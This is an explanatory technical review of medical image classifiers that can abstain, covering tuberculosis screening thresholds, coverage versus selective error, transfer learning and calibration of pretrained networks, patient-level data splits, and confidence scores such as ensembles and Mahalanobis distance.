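# Medical image classifiers that can decline to answer: transfer learning, rejection thresholds, and the trade-off between coverage and accuracy

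## Pretrained networks and classifiers that can decline to answer

A medical image classifier sorts images, such as X-rays or photographs of the retina, into diagnostic classes like "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". Developers usually build one by adapting a neural network that has already learned from other images, because labelled medical images are scarce. Some classifiers can also decline to answer when their confidence in an image falls below a set level, and a clinician reads the image instead. The remaining answers should contain fewer errors, but the clinician has more images to read.

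Between 2005 and 2010, a mobile X-ray unit in London screened homeless people, prisoners and people with drug or alcohol problems for tuberculosis, and a trained radiographer read the films. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, later ran software over 38,961 of those X-rays, one per person, to see how much of the reading it could have taken over. The software scored each X-ray from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. In the workflow they proposed, X-rays scoring below a cut-off are classed as normal without a human reading them, and the rest go to a human reader. With the cut-off at 39.8, the software would have cleared 21,660 people (56%), including 4 of the 87 with active tuberculosis.

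That software dates from 2016 and nobody acted on its scores, so the figures are better as a worked example than as a guide to current products. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) now conditionally recommends that screening programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

The London counts at that cut-off were these:

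| | Active tuberculosis | No active tuberculosis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reader | 83 | 17,218 | 17,301 |
| Cleared by the software | 4 | 21,656 | 21,660 |
| All | 87 | 38,874 | 38,961 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (83 of 87, or 95%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears (21,656 of 38,874, or 56%). Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease (87 of 38,961, or about 2 in 1,000).

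Prevalence was so low in London that a program could have ignored the images, called everyone healthy, and been right 99.8% of the time. Plain accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure there. Prevalence also affects how far a doctor can trust a "normal" result. Four missed patients among 21,660 cleared people is an error rate of about 1 in 5,400. If a hospital clinic ran the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on patients of whom one in ten had tuberculosis, the error rate among those cleared would be about 1 in 110, some fifty times higher.

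Melendez and colleagues also worked out the price of missing nobody. Catching all 87 patients pushed specificity down to 29%, which means that a human would read roughly 10,300 more X-rays to find four more patients. Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of readers and on what happens to a missed patient, and nothing inside the classifier can settle it. (They chose both cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the result, so a fresh batch of patients would probably give somewhat different figures.)

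Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, found the same trade-off in Uganda, where they screened 52,835 people with newer software that scores X-rays from 0 to 1. A high score led to a sputum test. Lowering the cut-off from the manufacturer's 0.5 to 0.1 raised the estimated sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% and cut specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. But the team did not collect sputum from the 83% of people who scored below 0.1, and the estimates assume that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity at the lower cut-off would be 74.5%. Any system that clears people without further testing has this problem, because the cases it misses are not counted.

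### From image to class probability

The London software combined a trained classifier of lung texture with a measure of lung shape. Deep neural networks have since become the leading approach. Such a network takes the brightness of every pixel and passes these numbers through many layers, each of which combines them using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. Near the end, the network has reduced the image to a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, its features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into class probabilities:

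pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k and m is the number of classes. If the raw scores are 2.0 for tuberculosis and 0.5 for no tuberculosis, the class probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18.

These numbers always add up to one, like probabilities, but a score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean that 82 of 100 such patients have the disease. Scores from commercial software can mislead in the same way. Of the 1,148 people in the Ugandan study who had a sputum result and a score of 0.9 or higher, only 272 (24%) tested positive, and Sung and colleagues warn against reading the scores directly as probabilities. A score can still rank patients usefully even when it is inaccurate as a probability.

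Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error on labelled images. Starting from random weights takes a very large number of images. The smallest EfficientNet, from a family of networks common in this field, has about five million weights. Two public tuberculosis collections that researchers often use, from Montgomery County in the United States and Shenzhen in China, hold 138 and 662 X-rays. Larger collections are slow to build because each label needs an expert or a laboratory test and the disease may be rare. The London unit X-rayed about 39,000 people to find its 87 cases, and laboratory culture confirmed only 61 of those.

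Transfer learning means reusing a network trained on one set of images as the starting point for another task. The first set is usually ImageNet, which has more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's early layers detect edges and textures, which X-rays also have, so they remain largely useful for medical images. The developer replaces the last layer, which sorts images into the original classes, with a new one for the medical classes, then trains the network on medical images. Linear probing trains only the new layer and keeps the pretrained weights frozen, while fine-tuning also updates the pretrained weights.

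Tuberculosis researchers have tried both approaches. *Ensemble of EfficientNets for the Diagnosis of Tuberculosis* describes fine-tuning five sizes of EfficientNet on the Montgomery and Shenzhen X-rays. In *A New Ensemble Transfer Learning Approach with Rejection Mechanism*, Hansun, Argha and colleagues (2024) used a method closer to linear probing, training separate classifiers on features from intermediate layers of pretrained EfficientNets. Pretraining helps with the shortage of training images but not with the shortage of test images. The fine-tuning study kept a quarter of each collection for testing, which for Montgomery is about 35 X-rays, so misclassifying one more image lowers the accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

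### The pair (f, g)

An abstaining classifier is a pair of functions, written (f, g). The function f is the ordinary classifier, which takes an image x and returns a class. The function g takes the same image and returns 1 to accept it, in which case the user sees f's answer, or 0 to reject it, in which case the user sees no answer. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, set out the usual way to build g. The developer picks a confidence score κ(x), a number that should be higher when f is more likely to be right, and a rejection threshold τ:

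g(x) = 1 if κ(x) > τ, otherwise 0

The most popular confidence score is simply the highest class probability, which is 0.82 in the example above.

Two quantities describe the result on n labelled test images. Write eᵢ = 1 if f gets image i wrong and eᵢ = 0 if f gets it right. Then:

coverage = (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)) / n

selective error = (g(x₁)·e₁ + … + g(xₙ)·eₙ) / (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ))

Coverage is the share of images the classifier answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. The London workflow is a one-sided example because its software either answers "normal" or declines to answer. Its coverage was 56% and its selective error about 0.02%.

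The table shows how coverage and selective error change with the threshold, using ten invented predictions ranked from most to least confident. Each row gives both values for a threshold just below that row's confidence.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
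| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.76 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.69 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.61 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Without rejection, the classifier gets three of ten cases wrong. A threshold of 0.70 leaves seven answers, one of them wrong. Raising the threshold further can only lower coverage, but it doesn't always lower selective error, which rises from 14% to 17% at 0.80 because the classifier rejects a correct answer. Any threshold high enough to reject the confident mistake at rank 5 also rejects the three correct answers ranked below it. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage for every threshold, and the area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it as one number.

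A low selective error is easy to get if coverage does not matter. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that is 99% accurate and rejects everything except its single most confident prediction. It has perfect selective accuracy but is useless. They propose that f should do no better than a coin toss on the images that g rejects, since otherwise the system is discarding predictions that are more often right than wrong. In the table, a threshold of 0.90 only just meets this criterion, as three of the six rejected predictions are correct.

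### Three reasons to give no answer

An image may fit more than one class. For example, a scar from healed tuberculosis can look much like active disease on a single film. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that more training data does not help in such cases, because the input lacks the information needed to separate the classes. More data also does not fix the similar confusion that arises when a model is too simple for its task. The Ugandan study gives a likely example of ambiguous images. Tuberculosis was about equally common in people under and over 40, yet 26% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, against 9% of the younger. Sung and colleagues think the likely cause is other lung conditions, including past tuberculosis that nobody had recognised.

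Class probabilities should catch many ambiguous images, because a network that has been trained on similar-looking images under both labels tends to give probabilities near the middle for the next one. If the true class probabilities were known, rejecting whenever the highest one is too low would be the best possible rule, but real networks only estimate them. Pugnana and colleagues note that the highest probability may be large for mistakes as well as for correct answers, as with the prediction at rank 5. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out that when f comes from a limited family, such as straight-line boundaries, the images that g should reject may all lie on one side of the boundary. No threshold on the distance from the boundary can then pick them out, so Cortes and colleagues train f and g together as separate functions.

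The second reason is that an image may be unlike anything in the training set, such as a child's chest X-ray given to software built for adults. WHO describes the development and evaluation of tuberculosis software for children as an urgent need. Class probabilities are a poor safeguard against unfamiliar images because softmax probabilities must sum to one across the known classes, with no option for "none of these". Kashani Motlagh and colleagues observe that with two classes the highest probability can never fall below 0.5, so a photograph of a cat would be classified as either tuberculosis or no tuberculosis, perhaps with high confidence. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) cites chest X-ray research in which standard networks often could not express this kind of uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a separate filter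 that compares each new image with the training images before the classifier runs, though the date of birth on the record would be enough to screen out children.

Finally, an image may be too poor to grade because it is blurred or underexposed, or because part of the lung is out of the frame. Hendrickx and colleagues count the output of broken sensors among the unfamiliar inputs, but in a clinic it makes sense to treat poor images separately because someone can take the X-ray again. A probability score catches only some of these images. Blur may lead to a probability near the middle, or it may hide a small lesion and lead to a confident "normal", which the London workflow would accept without further review. The London software therefore checked image quality before scoring. The check rejected none of the 38,961 X-rays, so either the films were all good or the check was lenient. The software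 could not process another 367 files because they were corrupt. *Failure-Aware Robustness Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Tuberculosis Detection* notes that most tests of tuberculosis classifiers use clean, curated images, so published accuracy figures are a weak guide to how the classifiers perform on poor ones.

### From character readers to deep networks

The theory of rejection began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions" appeared in December 1957, and the engineering society IEEE (1977) reprinted it in a collection on pattern recognition. In 1970 Chow derived the best rejection rule for known class probabilities, which weighs the loss from a refusal against the loss from an error, and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. That work dealt with ambiguous inputs,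 and by 1993 the literature also had the term "distance rejection" for refusing inputs too far from the training examples.

The subject's current terms, risk and coverage, come from a 2010 analysis of the trade-off by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener. Their approach lets a developer ask for the lowest error at, say, 80% coverage without first setting a penalty for refusals. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks, using a threshold on the highest class probability and a procedure for choosing that threshold that guarantees a target accuracy at a stated level of statistical confidence. Their method needs no retraining, so it works on any network that has already been adapted. Later methods train the network to abstain from the start. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, with most differences not statistically significant,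 which is a fair reason to try the simple threshold first.

*Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019), an early medical test of rejection, describes a system that learned from the X-rays of more than 85,000 patients to output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Rejecting fewer than a quarter of the images raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by 8% to 0.91. In a study with several human readers, the system's uncertainty also indicated where the readers made mistakes, so a rejected image may go to a person who also finds it hard. Some later systems take this into account. For example, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) introduced CoDoC, which learns when to use the AI's opinion and when to use the clinicians'.

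## Choosing and adapting the pretrained network

Before an abstaining classifier can produce confidence scores, its developer must choose a pretrained network, decide how much of it to retrain, and divide the labelled images. Most published comparisons of the first two choices measure only accuracy. Rejection also requires confidence scores that rank mistakes below correct answers, and a choice that raises accuracy can fail to improve that ranking or even make it worse.

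### What ImageNet weights add

For some medical tasks, ImageNet weights add little. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained several networks from both random and ImageNet weights on retinal photographs and chest X-rays (around 200,000 images each). The retinal task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes, that was severe enough to need a specialist. ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.6 million weights, reached an area under the ROC curve of 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. A plain network with 1.1 million weights scored 95.8% from either starting point. On the X-rays, pretraining helped ResNet-50 slightly with some findings and hurt it slightly with others, but these differences were mostly within the variation between repeated runs.

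Few hospitals have 200,000 labelled images, so Raghu and colleagues repeated the retinal test with 5,000. Pretraining lifted ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, but added at most 0.3 points to two networks about a third the size of ResNet-50. They attributed the difference to size, arguing that ResNet-50 has far too many weights to train well on 5,000 images alone and that pretraining compensates for this. The pretrained ResNet-50 still scored highest in the group, so a developer with a few thousand images would have had reason to choose it.

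The team also compared each layer's output before and after medical training. Only the lowest two layers stayed noticeably closer to a pretrained starting point than to a random one, which fits the idea that edge and texture detectors carry over and most other features do not. Part of the benefit of pretraining came from the scale of the weights rather than from the features, since random weights trained much faster once the team gave them the same scale as the pretrained ones.

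Later work has been more favorable to transfer learning. *HistoTransfer* (2021) cites a chest X-ray study by Ke and colleagues, which found that ImageNet pretraining significantly improved performance, although the networks that did best on ImageNet did not do best on X-rays. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues varied the amount of data, the type of network and the distance between the original and medical images. They concluded that transfer helps in most cases and that feature reuse is an important reason. Results are mixed partly because a diagnosis often depends on a small patch or a local change in texture, as *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) points out, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually shows one large object.

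All of these studies measured accuracy, on which networks trained from scratch for long enough can match pretrained ones. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) examined what else pretraining might change. On small everyday photographs, pretraining improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images even where accuracy hardly changed. It also reduced the harm from wrong labels. When the team randomly corrupted the training labels at eleven levels, from none to all of them, pretraining cut the average error on a ten-class task from 28.7% to 15.9%. This matters for medical collections whose labels are extracted automatically from reports.

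Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, can also improve confidence scores. In a 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, Ido Galil, Mohammed Dabbah and Ran El-Yaniv found that it improved uncertainty estimates more than pretraining on a larger dataset did. Neither study used medical images, so their findings are better treated as ideas to test than as a guide to choosing a network.

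### General or medical pretraining

Developers can now also start from networks pretrained by self-supervised learning, which replaces labels with tasks built from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden patches. DINOv2 was trained this way on 142 million general images from the internet, RETFound on 1.6 million retinal images, UNI on 100 million patches of pathology slides, and RAD-DINO on several public chest X-ray collections.

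Huang and Razavian (2026) compared the calibration of such networks in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*. They describe all of the networks as having the same architecture, ViT-Large, so the differences should come from pretraining. They used linear probing on nine datasets, three each of retinal photographs, pathology patches and chest X-rays. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and BioMedCLIP learned from 15 million images and captions in scientific articles.

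| Dataset | ImageNet-21k | DINOv2 | BioMedCLIP | Networks pretrained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 7.5 | 15.4 | 8.4 | RETFound-MAE 4.4, RETFound-DINOv2 8.6 |
| IDRiD (retina) | 11.5 | 9.4 | 10.2 | RETFound-MAE 4.8, RETFound-DINOv2 8.8 |
| APTOS 2019 (retina) | 12.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 | RETFound-MAE 7.6, RETFound-DINOv2 2.0 |
| CRC100k (pathology) | 19.9 | 6.2 | 10.2 | CTransPath 3.0, UNI 3.2 |
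| TCGA (pathology) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | CTransPath 1.4, UNI 7.0 |
| BraTS-Path (pathology) | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | CTransPath 7.9, UNI 1.6 |
| RSNA-Pneumonia (X-ray) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | MRM 2.1, RAD-DINO 1.3 |
| POLCOVID (X-ray) | 22.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | MRM 7.2, RAD-DINO 3.4 |
| COVID-Rad (X-ray) | 7.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 | MRM 6.7, RAD-DINO 1.5 |

A network pretrained on the same kind of image had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and BioMedCLIP had the lowest on the other two. The network pretrained on ImageNet-21k had the highest error on seven. This pattern is fairly strong, but not reliable enough to choose a network only by the kind of images it was pretrained on, since UNI was the most accurate of the five on TCGA but also the worst calibrated.

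Networks pretrained on medical images had the clearest advantage on X-rays. On COVID-Rad, RAD-DINO reached an area under the ROC curve of 99.2%, against 92.6% for DINOv2. The retinal results were much closer, and on the Retina dataset the better RETFound version (77.1%) scored below ImageNet-21k (79.5%). The other version, RETFound-MAE, had the lowest area under the ROC curve of the five networks on both Retina and IDRiD. It also had the lowest ECE on both, because its low confidence roughly matched its weak results.

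Huang and Razavian then tried two standard corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which the developer fits on held-out images, and label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels. Temperature scaling often helped the worst networks most, but they usually remained less well calibrated than the others. On POLCOVID it cut the ImageNet-21k network's calibration error from 22.4 to 10.0, while RAD-DINO's fell from 3.4 to 2.5. Label smoothing sometimes made calibration worse, raising CTransPath's error on CRC100k from 3.0 to 12.9. Some of the recalibrated figures look wrong. Dividing the raw scores by one number cannot change which class scores highest, yet DINOv2's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on APTOS fell from 60.4% to 51.1% after temperature scaling. Something else must have differed between those runs, so the recalibrated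 DINOv2 results on the retinal datasets deserve little weight.

They also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability; smaller sets are more useful. UNI and RAD-DINO gave much smaller sets than the general networks, but RETFound's were only slightly smaller. Improving calibration with temperature scaling or label smoothing did not shrink the sets, because conformal prediction takes its cut-off from held-out images, and that cut-off can shift with the rescaled probabilities. More accurate networks tended to give smaller sets.

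Huang and Razavian did not measure selective error, so their results bear on rejection only indirectly. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives every image a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no reason to reject one image before another. With two classes, temperature scaling can change the ECE a great deal without changing how the classifier ranks images by confidence, so at any given coverage it rejects the same images as before.

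*Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) did measure the ranking. The team, from the company Qure.ai, pretrained image networks of one architecture on 1.4 million chest X-rays and their reports. The baseline, Med-CLIP, learned to match X-rays with reports that describe similar findings. The new networks, Med-AR-8B and Med-AR-2B, each learned alongside a language model that had to write out structured findings from the image, with extra training on marked regions. The language models had 8 billion and 2 billion weights respectively. The team discarded them after pretraining, then fine-tuned all three image networks with the same type of final classifier.

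Each cell below gives the average area under the ROC curve (higher is better), then the excess AURC (lower is better), which is the part of the AURC due to poor ranking of errors.

| Dataset | Med-CLIP | Med-AR-8B | Med-AR-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.878 / 0.196 | 0.897 / 0.169 | 0.886 / 0.179 |
| PadChest | 0.866 / 0.314 | 0.872 / 0.217 | 0.880 / 0.274 |
| CheXpert | 0.859 / 0.212 | 0.876 / 0.191 | 0.842 / 0.162 |
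| Qure.ai's internal dataset | 0.908 / 0.014 | 0.911 / 0.070 | 0.914 / 0.073 |

On the three public datasets, both new networks were better than Med-CLIP at ranking their answers so that errors would be withheld first. On the internal dataset, their ranking was about five times worse than Med-CLIP's, although they were slightly better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. On CheXpert, Med-AR-2B was the weakest classifier but had the best ranking, so anyone choosing a network by accuracy would have passed it over.

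These results do not show that medical pretraining beats general pretraining, because the baseline was also pretrained on medical data. They also do not show which change helped, because the new approach used both different training targets and a different method. A language model extracted most of the labels from reports. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a low error rate can come largely from correct "absent" answers.

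Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned seven other pretrained networks. RAD-DINO, which did so well in Huang and Razavian's study, came eighth of ten on the common findings in CheXpert. The two studies used different datasets and retrained different amounts of the network, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which network would work best at a third hospital. A sensible developer would shortlist a general network and two or three medical ones, train a final layer on each, and compare their accuracy and AURC on the hospital's own images. This takes little compute because each frozen network has to process each image only once.

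### How much of the network to retrain

Between linear probing and full fine-tuning are low-rank adapters, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freeze each pretrained weight matrix W and add a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is an n × n matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. For n = 1,024 and r = 16, the correction has 32,768 trainable numbers, about 3% of the 1,048,576 in W.

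Fine-tuning can make a network overconfident. The usual training loss penalizes any probability below 1 for the correct class, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower the loss by enlarging its raw scores. This pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without making any more predictions correct. Huang and Razavian chose linear probing partly to limit this, and partly because some providers release only a network's features and withhold its weights to protect patients' privacy, which rules out fine-tuning. Linear probing doesn't remove the risk. The IDRiD training set has 329 images and a ViT-Large network produces 1,024 features for each, so the final layer alone has enough weights to fit every label.

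Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent accuracy ranking among frozen, adapter-based, partly retrained and fully retrained networks. In one brain tumour study they describe, a fully fine-tuned UNI and a frozen UNI with linear probing performed similarly on local patients, but the frozen one did better on patients from elsewhere. In a study of CT scans, full fine-tuning had the higher balanced accuracy when all the labels were available (0.804 against 0.779), but its performance fell faster as the number of labels was reduced.

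Retraining the last blocks of the same network can help or hurt. In one study of retinal scans, retraining the top four blocks of RETFound raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.987 to 0.997, but in another study, retraining its last two blocks lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%. Results for adapters are also mixed. LoRA trained 68,100 weights to outline organs on CT scans, compared with 62.1 million for full fine-tuning. It did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty. Only 10 of the 705 studies reported anything on calibration or uncertainty, so the effect of these choices on rejection is largely unknown.

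The most direct evidence against LoRA comes from tests on degraded images. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted two networks that outline structures such as polyps and brain tumours, then added blur, noise, reflections and other faults to the test images. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. The average score fell by 0.048 with LoRA, 0.025 with full fine-tuning, and 0.029 with training only the network's output stage, which is the closest match to linear probing. LoRA's loss also grew faster as the images got worse, from 0.028 for mild faults to 0.065 for severe ones.

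The two networks differed widely, which the headline ratio does not show. Under general faults such as blur and noise, LoRA lost 0.051 on SAM-Med2D, while full fine-tuning lost 0.019. On MedSAM the losses were nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA was also less accurate on clean images, so it may have been a poor fit for SAM-Med2D. More importantly, outlining is a different task from classification, and the team measured no confidence scores. A classifier that loses accuracy on blurred images might still reject most of them, while one that keeps its accuracy might be confident in the errors it does make. The result is a good reason to include degraded images when testing a LoRA classifier, but not enough to rule LoRA out.

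Fine-tuning can also make a network more robust without improving its calibration. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten pathology networks to ignore differences between scanners and stains. All ten improved on a benchmark of how strongly a network's features reflect tissue type rather than hospital, and their average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Calibration, measured afterwards with the networks frozen, improved for five of them and worsened for the other five.

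Linear probing is the natural first attempt because it takes little compute, works when the weights are unavailable, and sets a baseline. Full fine-tuning or LoRA is worth the extra compute if it beats that baseline in both AURC and accuracy on patients outside the training data. Retraining changes the confidence scores, so the fine-tuned network needs its own rejection threshold.

### Dividing the images by patient

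Images of the same patient can share features unrelated to disease. Two retinal photographs of one eye show the same pattern of blood vessels, and two chest X-rays may show the same pacemaker or old rib fracture. If one image is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a network can classify the second correctly by recognizing the patient. Phuntsho and colleagues list this general kind of data leakage among the ways adapted networks fail.

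The overlap can be large. Suppose each patient has four images, and the developer assigns images at random, 70% to training, 10% to calibration and 20% to testing. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other three images is in the training set is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so about 97% of test images show a patient from the training set. With only two images per patient, the figure is still 70%.

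Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network is right on 98% of images of patients it trained on and 80% of images of new patients. Its accuracy would be about 97.5% on the leaky test set but 80% in the clinic.

Leakage does further damage in a classifier that can abstain, because the developer uses the calibration set to choose the rejection threshold, and leaked images make high confidence look safer than it is. Suppose the target is a selective error of at most 2%, and a confidence threshold of 0.80 meets it on a leaky calibration set. Among new patients, 10% of the answers above that threshold might be wrong. If the test set leaks as well, the error measured there will also be about 2%, and the developer will discover the problem only after the classifier is in use.

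A safer procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside all patients from at least one other hospital, preferably one with different scanners, as the external test set.
2. Group everything that belongs to one patient, including both eyes, repeat visits and every patch cut from a slide. Remove duplicates where the data combine several public collections.
3. Divide the remaining patients, for example 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Split patients with and without the disease separately, so that each set gets its share of both.
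4. Choose the pretrained network, the amount of retraining and the stopping point within the training patients. Cross-validation does this by training on four fifths of them, measuring on the remaining fifth, and rotating until each fifth has had its turn.
5. Once the weights are final, use the calibration set to adjust confidence and set the threshold.
6. Run the internal test set once, then the external one, with the same threshold.

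For a rare disease, the number of patients who have it limits training, calibration and testing. A 60/20/20 split of the 87 tuberculosis patients in the London screening programme would leave about 17 for calibration and 17 for testing, and each missed case among the 17 test patients would lower the measured sensitivity by about six percentage points. Developers may need to collect more positive cases or accept a wide margin of error on sensitivity, the figure that matters most.

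Splitting by patient doesn't control for differences between hospitals, because the same hospital still appears in both the training and test sets. Filiot and colleagues grouped tissue patches from five Dutch centres by the similarity of their features in Phikon-v2, a pathology network, and compared the groups with the true categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before their retraining, the groups matched the hospital at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00; afterwards, the figures were 0.01 and 0.67. If most of the cancers in a dataset came from one hospital, a classifier built on the original features could be accurate and confident by recognizing that hospital's stain, and no internal test would reveal the problem. An external test set can expose it, but only 173 of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed (24.5%) had one.

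A related problem arises when a network pretrained on medical images is tested on public ones. RETFound and RAD-DINO were pretrained partly or wholly on public collections, so a public test set may contain images already used in pretraining. Pretraining used those images without diagnoses, which makes the leak milder, but the network's features may still suit them better than new images. The developer can check the list of pretraining datasets or, more safely, test on images that the hospital took after the network's release.

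## Scoring how sure the model is

After training the network, the developer needs a confidence score κ(x) to decide which answers to withhold. Most scores can be computed from the trained network without further training. They differ in how much computation they need and in whether they can detect images that are ambiguous, unfamiliar, or too poor in quality to grade.

In the table, p₁ to pₘ are the class probabilities for one image, and p̄₁ to p̄ₘ are their averages over several predictions on that image. φ(x) stands for the image's features.

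| Score | Formula (higher means more confident) | Extra cost | Picks out mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | max pₖ | none | ambiguous images |
| Margin | highest pₖ minus second-highest pₖ | none | ambiguous images |
| Negative entropy | Σ pₖ log pₖ | none | ambiguous images |
| Monte Carlo dropout | max p̄ₖ over many passes through one network | often 100 predictions per image | ambiguous images, some unfamiliar ones |
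| Deep ensemble | max p̄ₖ over several networks | training and running every network | ambiguous images, some unfamiliar ones |
| Feature distance | minus the distance from φ(x) to the training images' features | one pass over the training images | unfamiliar images |

None of these scores measures image quality, so the system still needs a separate quality check.

### One prediction per image

With two classes, the highest probability, the margin and the entropy all rank the images identically, so it makes no difference which one the developer uses. If the highest probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1, and the entropy falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1.

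With three or more classes, the highest probability, the margin between the top two probabilities, and the entropy can rank images differently. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0 for one image, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for another. The highest probability is the same for both. The second image is more certain by margin (0.40 against 0.20), but the first is more certain by entropy (0.67 against 0.95, where lower means more certain). This is because the margin shrinks when two diagnoses are close, while entropy grows when the probability is spread over many. A developer can compute all three scores on held-out images and compare their area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) with very little extra computation.

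All three scores share the weakness of class probabilities on unfamiliar images. Pugnana and colleagues tested their abstaining classifiers on images of random pixels, which an ideal system would always reject. No method did so on all 20 image datasets. On one set of small microscope images of tissue, most methods accepted nearly all of the noise. The best method on average, an ensemble scored by entropy, still answered 22% of the noise images.

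### Several predictions per image

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of their units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the class probabilities. A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities from separately trained networks.

Repeated predictions add information about disagreement. Suppose two predictions put the probability of cancer at 0.95 and 0.05, while for another image both put it at 0.50. The average is 0.50 in each case, so the highest average probability cannot tell the two images apart. Entropy can, if the developer splits it in two:

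entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

For both images the entropy of the average is 0.69. For the image with two predictions of 0.50, all of this is average entropy, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. For the other image, the average entropy is 0.20 and the remaining 0.49 is disagreement. Disagreement is the better sign that an image is unfamiliar, because networks that learned to agree on the training images may disagree on others. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) therefore compares the highest average probability, the entropy of the average and the average entropy as separate scores on X-rays, skin images, cell microscopy and lung CT.

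Monte Carlo dropout has added little. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, ran 100 passes per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. At 80% coverage, the selective error was 1.08% with Monte Carlo dropout and 1.05% with the highest class probability from a single pass.

Ensembles have a better record, though the gain is often small. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks ranked first at every coverage level, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from them at each level. The benchmark reports each method's selective error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the most common class. With two classes and 99% coverage, this fraction was 0.485 for the ensembles and 0.488 for single networks that used their highest class probability as the confidence score. The gap was wider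 with more classes, at 0.182 against 0.197.

An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network start with the same weights in every layer except the last, so their mistakes are probably similar. Fine-tuning two or three different pretrained networks should give more variety for the same amount of compute.

### Distance from the training images

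An unfamiliar image should produce features unlike those of the training images. One common measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = minₖ √[(φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)]

Here μₖ is the average feature list for training images of class k, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. Dividing by Σ prevents features that vary widely among ordinary images from dominating the distance. The confidence score is −d(x).

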